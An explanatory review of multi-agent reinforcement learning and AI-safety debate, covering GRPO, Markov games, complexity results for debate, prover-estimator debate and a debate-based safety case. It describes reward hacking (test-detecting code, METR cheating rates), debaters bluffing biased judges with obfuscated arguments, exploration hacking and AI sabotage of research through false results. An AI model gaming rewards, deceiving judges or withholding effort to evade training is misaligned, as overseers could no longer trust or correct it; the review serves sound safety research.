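# How multi-agent reinforcement learning and debate shape the incentives of language-model agents

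## How rewards shape language models, alone and together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains two or more models, or one model in several roles, on rewards that depend on how they interact. In debate, language models exchange arguments about a question, and in the best-known form a judge decides which side wins. Language-model agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. They increasingly work alongside or bargain with other agents, so what each one learns to do depends partly on what the others do. Debate also interests AI safety researchers because developers want to supervise models on work that no person can easily check, and a second model that looks for mistakes might help.

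### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more probable. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule that maps what it reads to what it writes or does.

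One step of training goes roughly like this. The model writes several answers to the same question. Something scores each answer. The training program then makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the worse-than-average ones less likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the rule behind this step, the policy-gradient update, in essentially this form:

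Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(answer | question)

Here π is the policy and θ are its weights. The term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make this answer more likely. A is the advantage, a number for how much better the answer did than expected. A positive advantage moves the weights in the direction of the ∇ term, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

Judging whether an answer is better than expected requires an estimate of the expected score. One established method trains a second large model to predict it, which takes a lot of compute. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong answer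 an advantage of −0.5.

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.5 here, giving +1 and −1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue against the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, it multiplies each advantage by about 2.3 instead of 2. Lambert notes that dropping it reduces the weight on hard questions with one lucky success, which may be the ones most worth learning from. Either way, the main step is subtracting the mean, which makes above-average scores positive and below-average scores negative.

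Two features of this method are important when several agents are involved. The method scores answers only relative to one another, so if all four answers score 1, or all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. It also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so rewarding a correct answer reinforces any bad steps in it. Working out which action deserves credit for a result is called credit assignment, and it is harder when a team produces the result.

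### Where rewards come from, and how they go wrong

The score can come from a program, as in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs tests.

People can also supply the score by rating answers, but they are too slow to rate the millions that training may produce, so developers usually train a separate reward model to predict their ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, the judgments themselves come from a model, typically a language model acting as judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used such a judge to assess each solution to a mathematics problem eight times. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts, so six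 out of eight earned 0.75. RLAIF is attractive because a judge model can at least give an opinion on work that no program can check, such as a summary of a long document or open-ended research.

All of these scores stand in for something else. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, which stand in for working code. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting a difference between the score and the real aim instead of doing the task. In an early case, a simulated boat circled endlessly to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race.

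Training makes such behaviour more common through the policy-gradient update. A program that detects its tests and returns the expected output scores 1, just like a program that works, so the update makes the model more likely to write both kinds. This can happen without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to Rogero, OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to text with mischievous creatures in it. OpenAI then trained further models on the resulting text, which spread the habit.

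Rogero reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the rate at 80%, and a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. These results date from 2025 and are weak evidence of the rate in current models, but they show that a plain instruction can fail to override what a model has learned.

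When training with a judge model's reward goes wrong, the reward usually rises while the quality of the work falls. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a single model against a weaker judge on mathematics problems. They could detect it only because they had an answer key, which they used for measurement but not for training. The tasks for which people most want AI judges have no answer key, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

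One common defence is to penalise the policy for drifting too far from the model as it was before training. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned reward model is accurate only for text similar to the text it was trained on, so the penalty keeps the policy in that region. Presumably, the penalty also leaves the policy less room to learn anything useful. An opponent would instead leave the policy free to move and try to give the judge better information.

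### Adding a second agent

A Markov game is the standard description of several agents acting in one environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions open to each agent, a rule for how the state changes after everyone acts, a starting point, and a reward for each agent. With n agents, the reward of agent i is

rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

where s is the state and a₁ to aₙ are the actions of all the agents, not only its own. For language models, the state is usually the conversation so far and an action is a message, a proposal or a tool call.

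The agents' incentives depend almost entirely on how their rewards relate to each other. In a zero-sum game, such as the debate game of Kenton and colleagues, one player's gain is the other's loss. A generator writes a solution, and a critic argues that it is wrong. If the generator earns r from the judge, the critic earns 1 − r. The two rewards add up to 1, so this is technically a constant-sum game, but the incentives are the same.

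With a shared reward, every team member receives the same reward for the joint result. Games with partly conflicting interests fall between this and pure competition. Agents in these games can gain at each other's expense, but they can also both gain or both lose. A bargaining game in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate both shared rewards and partly conflicting interests. Two language models divide hats, books and balls, which are worth different amounts to each of them. Both submit claims at the same time, and if the claims on an item exceed the supply, the game divides it in proportion to the claims.

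A simplified version has ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 points to agent A and 1 point to agent B, and a book is worth 1 point to A and 10 to B. Each agent can claim either only its favourite kind of item or everything.

| A claims | B claims | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hats only | books only | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| everything | books only | 105 | 50 | 155 |
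| hats only | everything | 50 | 105 | 155 |
| everything | everything | 55 | 55 | 110 |

If each agent's reward is its own points, their interests partly conflict. A gets more points by claiming everything, whatever B does (105 instead of 100, or 55 instead of 50), and the same holds for B. If both claim everything, each gets 55 points when they could have had 100. Such games are called social dilemmas. If both agents instead receive the total as their reward in the same game, an agent that claims everything lowers its own reward, because it lowers the total. Piche and colleagues trained agents on such summed rewards as one of their comparisons.

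An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. With separate rewards, the bottom row of the table is an equilibrium because an agent that gives up its claim to the other's favourite sees its reward drop from 55 to 50. With a shared reward, the top row is the equilibrium. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, as the bottom row is, because the definition doesn't rule out gains from several players changing strategy together. Training may also not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Each agent's learning changes the conditions under which the others learn, but in naive multi-agent reinforcement learning each agent maximises its own reward by the ordinary update and treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

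### Self-play

In self-play, a model trains against current or earlier copies of itself, which is the easiest way to supply the other player. Kenton and colleagues trained one set of weights as both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. Each role supplied about half of every training batch.

A model that always plays against its newest copy can become good at beating its recent self but bad at handling strategies it met earlier and has since abandoned. To avoid this, Piche and colleagues stored past versions of the model and, with a set probability, drew each game's opponent from them. Storing many versions was practical because they trained only a small add-on to the language model's weights.

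The group comparison also works in games, with some adjustment. Kenton and colleagues hold the earlier turns of a debate fixed and sample several versions of one later turn. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the same solution, and the generator then receives six, six, two and two of the judge's eight votes. The critic's rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. The two successful critiques have an advantage of +0.25 over the mean of 0.5, so a group-relative update makes critiques like them more likely, whether they exposed a real error or bluffed the judge. If one side wins every time by the same margin, all the advantages are zero and neither side learns, which is one reason a lopsided contest is poor training.

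### Two methods called debate

In adversarial debate, models argue against each other and a judge's verdict sets their rewards. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models. Researchers also run these debates without training the models, mostly to test whether the arguments help a judge, but the 2018 proposal concerns how the prospect of winning or losing changes a model over many rounds of training.

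Consensus debate uses existing models to get a better answer to a question, and in its basic form it doesn't change their weights. Several models, often copies of one, answer the question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. They then agree on an answer or vote. No model is rewarded for winning, so none has anything to gain from misleading anyone. Good results from consensus debate are therefore weak evidence about adversarial debate.

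### Two hopes, and the evidence that bears on them

Adversarial debate is meant to make a judge harder to fool by adding an opponent. A judge who could never find the flaw in a long argument may still recognise it when someone points it out. Kenton and colleagues add that this protection might keep up as the policy improves, because the critic is the policy itself. But the critic also earns its reward by persuading the judge, so it can exploit a weakness in the judge, such as a bias towards long or confident text, to make a correct answer lose. Adding a critic therefore adds a second source of judge hacking, the form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors.

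In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the hope is instead that agents trained together will learn to cooperate. A shared reward favours cooperation by design, though an agent that contributes nothing earns as much as one that does all the work. With separate rewards, bargaining suggests that agents will not learn to cooperate, at least in a single round. Piche and colleagues took seriously the possibility that language models would avoid this outcome because, unlike the small networks of earlier research, they start this training with human-like social norms, which might persist.

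Four kinds of evidence bear on both hopes, and each answers a different question. A proof establishes what ideal players would do in a game that meets stated assumptions, which real judges and models may not meet. An experiment with fixed models measures whether arguments or discussion improve decisions before training has given the models practice at exploiting the judge. A training experiment shows which behaviour the rewards produce, usually on tasks with an answer key so that researchers can tell progress from hacking. A study of a working team shows behaviour under conditions close to real use, but so much varies at once that the cause of a failure can be hard to isolate.

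## What has been proved about debate

The proofs about adversarial debate use computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The central question is how hard a problem a weak judge can settle by listening to two strong debaters who compete to win. By convention, one debater, Alice, defends an answer and the other, Bob, attacks it. The debaters in the proofs are algorithms, and the judge usually is too.

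### From one adviser to two opponents

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check, even if no fast algorithm can find it. For example, a large sudoku puzzle may be hard to solve, but a filled grid is easy to check. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, such as working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

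Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, showed that a fast judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by listening to two opposing debaters who play optimally. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, and they put no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the table, q is the question, x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply.

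| Who advises the judge | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice | some x makes H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | some x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob, for polynomially many turns | the same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

The judge must be able to check Alice's whole proof if she is the only adviser. When Bob can reply, her statement wins only if none of his possible replies defeats it, so the judge can rely on him to find any weak point.

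In the simplest example, the debaters narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose Alice claims that a program ends in a certain state after 1,024 steps, Bob says she is lying, and the judge can check only a single step. Alice must also state what the program's memory contains after step 512. If her final state is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains an error, and Bob names the half that he says is false. Alice then states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. Each choice halves the disputed stretch, so after ten choices only one step remains, which the judge checks. If Alice has told the truth throughout, every stretch that Bob can choose is correct and he loses.

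Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so 100 rounds would settle a dispute over 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could run. But to choose the correct half in the first round, Bob has to know the true state after 2⁹⁹ steps. He can know it only because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Much of the later theory is about debaters whose computing power is limited.

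Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The halving method also fails for programs that involve chance. The researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judge is human too, but say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives an informal example about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might change their mind at every turn, so the debate should end when a debater has no answer left, not when the judge feels sure. The debate can be short even when the full set of arguments is enormous, because it follows a single line of argument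 instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination, a later addition to the rules, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what happened afterwards. This makes it harder for the opponent to change its story midway. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that cross-examination extends the 2018 result to NEXP, the class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. When they tried debate in 2020 with people as both debaters and judges, they found a strategy that exploits the limits of real debaters.

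On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, an honest debater who picks a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

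Prime numbers give an example. A computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast general way to find the factors of one that isn't. Suppose x is the product of two large primes. Bob runs the test and says that x is not prime. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and asserts that neither range contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of these assertions is false, but to say which, he would need to know roughly where a factor lies. If he could tell every time Alice split the range again, he could factor x. If he had to guess, he would need to be right about 1,000 times in a row for a factor about 1,000 bits long.

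Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool anyone, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that his failure to find the error proves little. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones. In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process many times. Eventually the debater has many plausible assumptions, several of them false, and almost any conclusion follows from them.

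Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument tree and already had about 30 statements. To side with the honest debater, the judge would have needed to believe many of them with at least 99% confidence, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally err. In practice, the debaters must be able to write out or search the whole argument, so debate loses most of the advantage that the PSPACE theorem seemed to give it. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions fall outside this limit. For example, long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in an answer even when the expert has no chain of steps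 that a layperson could check.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, deal with obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her work. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any query. Their method applies to problems that a person could in principle check by answering many such queries. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, including her prediction of the human answer wherever the work calls for human judgement. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks it with at most one real human judgement.

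A false conclusion can't rest on a hidden step, because Bob can go through the transcript and find the error. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The method is called "doubly-efficient" because it limits both the honest debater's computation and the judge's work. This improves on the 2018 theorem, in which the honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computation to win.

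People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also analyze the case in which each human answer is a random draw from a population of raters. Alice then predicts a probability for each answer, and Bob can challenge a prediction. This works only if the final conclusion is not too sensitive to small errors. They measure sensitivity by a number K, defined so that if the probability of every answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by less than Kδ. A conclusion based on the average opinion in a population is robust in this sense, but one that depends on whether an odd number of people said yes is not, because one changed answer reverses it.

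The number of human judgements is then on the order of K², which is independent of T as long as K is. That number can still be very large. With K = 1 and the constants printed in the protocol, the judge would have to collect about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system would presumably settle for a much weaker guarantee. The theorem establishes how the number of judgements grows, but gives little idea of how large it would be.

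The larger problem is the length of the transcript. For a big software change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post to the 2024 paper, explains why this may be infeasible. A model may have learned shortcuts during training that let it solve a problem in relatively few steps, none of which a person could check. A version of the solution that a person could check might be as long as the whole training dataset.

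Expanding only the disputed part of an argument shortens the transcript, but it allows obfuscated arguments again. Suppose the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could follow. The full transcript has a million steps. If Alice instead writes her 1,000 short steps and expands only the one Bob picks, she writes 2,000. But she can arrange the short steps so that exactly one is false and neither debater knows which, so Bob cannot reliably pick the false one.

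### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, recursive form but never requires Bob to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice is the prover, who splits claims into parts, and Bob is the estimator, who gives each part a probability of being true. Alice has to show where Bob's probabilities are wrong.

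The debate begins with Alice's answer to the question and Bob's probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims, with a fixed rule for working out the claim from the answers to them.
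3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule, which yields 1 or 0 for the claim. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
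5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. Rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so this judgement counts most.

Suppose Bob assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 0.5. Alice says 0.9 was too high and earns 0.4 on average, before the round's multiplier. Bob can avoid such losses only by keeping his estimates consistent from the first claim down to the one a human judges.

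The prime-number example shows how this counters an obfuscated argument. Alice falsely claims that x is prime and splits the possible factors up to the square root of x into four intervals that seem equally likely to contain one. Bob knows that exactly one interval contains a factor, but he doesn't know which. He gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 0.75 and gives zero probability to all four being true. These estimates are consistent with his view that x is not prime, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then has to pick an interval, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she says that 0.75 is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four, measured against the truth, so her average gain is zero.

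Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about this game. Completeness concerns an honest Alice. If she can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and her way of splitting the problem is stable in a sense explained below, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, however powerful. Here d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how unstable the argument is. Soundness concerns any Alice, honest or not. For each strategy she might use, there is an estimator that holds her average reward to at most

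(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error term that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Bob's computation is measured relative to Alice's, so he doesn't need to solve problems that are out of reach for both. Soundness holds even when Alice's argument is unstable and obfuscated.

The difference in reward between honesty and dishonesty can be very small. With ρ = 4 and d = 4, an honest Alice earns at least 1/1,024, and an Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/1,024 plus η. These bounds guarantee that the honest Alice earns more only if η is below about 0.0002. Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which is about 26 million at that value, and with 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. The second factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theory only makes sense with a few subclaims per round.

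### What makes an argument stable

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of getting the wrong answer, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are arranged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a conclusion that depends on a majority of scientific studies. If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, overturning 2 of the 8 removes the majority. Choosing the 2 at random overturns each favourable study with probability 1/4 but removes the majority every time, so ρ is 4.

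An argument that needs all of its parts is less stable. If a conclusion requires ten subclaims and each fails with probability ε, never two at once, the conclusion fails with probability 10ε, so ρ is 10. Typical mathematical proofs have this form. Because Alice's argument about prime numbers has it too, a dishonest Bob could have given exactly the same answers if x had really been prime, with 0.75 for each interval and zero for all four together. Alice would then have been right, but each of Bob's probabilities would have been only 0.25 too low. To make up for this, rewards grow by a factor of ρ per round, and the less stable the argument, the smaller the reward for honesty at the start.

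If every feasible way of splitting a problem is too unstable, the protocol rejects even a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the safe side, since instability makes the protocol less useful but does not let false arguments through. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of a question and prover-estimator debate for the parts that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. It is unknown how many questions of practical importance have stable arguments.

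These guarantees come from the July 2026 version of the paper. The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim on its own). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the error.

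The earlier version also proposed creating stability by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. A critical post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, objects that a prover could supply evidence that passes any independence check a judge could run but is correlated enough to make the vote unreliable. The July 2026 paper no longer contains that construction, so the objection doesn't affect its theorem, but it still applies to any attempt to make a fragile argument stable by adding more evidence.

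### Why the prover moves first

The equilibrium in this theory is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other player, Bob, responds to it. An honest Alice loses nothing by committing first, because she does well against every possible Bob. Bob's side of the proof requires her to commit first, because it builds his strategy by repeatedly testing which errors this particular Alice could notice. A different Alice might be able to exploit errors in the same probabilities.

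Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that she can answer the subclaims and that her arguments are stable on nearly all questions. The ε measures how far those conditions and the equilibrium are from holding exactly. They infer that training should update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces a nearly best response, rather than updating both roles together as ordinary self-play does.

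The proof shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It constructs his probabilities by gradient descent, comparing them at each step with the true answers. Obtaining those answers would take exponential computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run the procedure. Training would have to find a comparable Bob another way, using only the rewards from the game.

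The guarantee is also an average over questions. The judge's rewards may favour the wrong side on a particular question, and honesty is the better strategy only over many debates. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, a useful training signal takes on the order of 4¹⁰, or about a million, debates. A simpler recursive debate, in which Bob picks at random from ten subclaims per round, would need about ten billion.

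### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is scarce, so another line of work measures how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, taken from the question and the debate transcript, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. For problems in PSPACE/poly, this number is on the order of log n, where n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly is slightly larger than PSPACE because it also allows the judge a fixed set of notes for each question length.

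They also prove a more concrete bound for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the bound is 20 + 3 = 23 bits, although Alice's transcript is more than a million bits long.

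The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the question's n bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂(n). Choosing positions at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

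The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues imply that a question a million bits long needs at least about 20 queries. If the most efficient circuit for checking the debate has n³ gates, where n is the length of the question, the upper bound is 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 queries, which is still remarkably few. The theorems therefore don't quite support the paper's conclusion that about 20 queries are enough regardless of how complex the problem is.

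The result doesn't solve the problem of obfuscation, because it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists more realistic debaters as an open problem. The result also covers only how much the judge has to read, not how hard the material is to judge. Checking a gate is mechanical, but a person asked whether a medical study has a serious flaw may have only one paragraph to read and still get the answer wrong.

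### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

Most of this theory assumes that the judge is right, or at worst that judgements are noisy. Averaging more judgements reduces noise. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Asking more people with the same bias doesn't correct these errors.

Debate can make such errors more important. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of possible questions. The judge would rarely err on questions chosen at random, but a recursive debate ends with a single small question that the debaters' choices select, and a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weak points can try to steer the debate to one of them. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched an analysis that reaches this conclusion,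 though it seems to be more an outline of an argument than a finished theorem.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes to make the problem tractable by assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming anyone knows which. Bob can then alter some of the judge's answers. The idea is presumably that if Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of judgements, including the mistaken ones. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. The guarantee depends on ε being right, and measuring it would require the right answers to questions that people systematically get wrong.

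Voudouris's partial remedy is a jury. Juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly independent and can do harm when the jurors share a bias. Suppose eleven jurors vote independently and the majority decides. On questions that each juror gets right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. On questions where a shared bias lowers each juror's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. A dishonest debater would aim for these biased questions, on which a jury does worse than a single juror.

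*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of correlated errors. If each of K judges errs with probability e, and the correlation between their errors is c, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

(1/K) · e(1 − e) · [1 + (K − 1)c]

If the errors of eleven judges are uncorrelated (c = 0), the variance of their average score is 1/11 of a single judge's. With a correlation of c = 0.5 it is 6/11, and with c = 1 the extra judges do not reduce the variance. The model judges in the study made mostly the same mistakes. The best three-judge panel reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

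*RoPoLL*, a theoretical and experimental study of model juries, shows that a single corrupted judge can distort a simple average of scores without limit, while a more robust kind of average tolerates corruption of up to half the panel. This guarantee does not cover a bias that most of the panel shares, so finding judges who make different mistakes is probably more useful than improving how their scores are combined.

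### From theorem to trained model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training in this way. Their example is a somewhat superhuman AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument needs four claims:

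1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small after the system goes into use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The theorems bear only on claim 2, and only under their assumptions about stability, the debaters' knowledge and the quality of human judgement. Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, before its main theorem was corrected. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, though they hope better techniques will change this.

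A long training run doesn't guarantee that debaters reach the equilibrium, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it would rather people didn't know about. Both debaters' rewards could then appear stable at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

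Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up substantial reward, but say they don't know how to get one. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward barely falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. They consider this an easier target than ruling out every kind of hidden scheming, because reward in a well-defined game can be measured.

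The assumption about human input is that people's judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up. If they don't, debaters could win by giving answers that match the judges' mistakes. To make the assumption more plausible, Buhl and colleagues restrict the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. They exclude value judgements because they expect people to have more systematic biases there.

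A model that was honest on its training questions may not stay honest on new ones, so Buhl and colleagues would continue debate training while the system is in use. This protects against harm only if a few bad decisions can't do much damage before the next update. Let D be the largest loss from a single decision and k the delay before retraining. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions is at most on the order of Dk√T, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls as 1/√T. Going from 10,000 decisions to a million lowers that bound by a factor of ten. If one decision could be catastrophic, D is so large that the bound gives no useful protection.

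For this reason the sketch confines the system tightly. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper. The operators then reset the machines, which erases its working state. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this style of safety case, including the one by Buhl and colleagues, for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI safety cases mostly serve to justify a finished system when it is deployed.

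## What theory predicts when agents learn together

The debate theorems describe players at an equilibrium but don't show that training will reach it. A model that learns alone faces a fixed problem, because a given answer to a given question keeps earning the same score. When several agents learn at once, each update to one of them changes which behaviour earns the others the most reward, which researchers call non-stationarity.

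### A moving target

Matching pennies shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Two players each choose heads or tails. A wins a point from B if the choices match, and B wins a point from A if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal chances. Players who keep adjusting to each other's current habits go round in a circle instead:

| Current habits | Who is losing | What the loser learns |
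|---|---|---|
| both mostly heads | B | play tails |
| A heads, B tails | A | play tails |
| both mostly tails | B | play heads |
| A tails, B heads | A | play heads, which leads back to the first row |

Let a be A's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let b be the same for B. A's average score is ab and B's is −ab. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

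new a = a + ηb

new b = b − ηa

Squaring and adding these gives (new a)² + (new b)² = (1 + η²)(a² + b²). The equilibrium is at a = b = 0, so every step takes the players slightly further from it. With η = 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 steps and multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by about 1.37.

Smaller steps don't solve the problem. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that in zero-sum games like this one, players using a broad family of learning rules repeatedly return close to where they started, even in the limit of infinitely small steps. Their average behaviour over time approaches the equilibrium, but a developer who keeps only the final version of a model gets one point on the cycle. In simulations from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), naive learners with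 exact gradients never settled at the equilibrium of repeated matching pennies. They ended up with nearly fixed habits that an opponent could easily exploit.

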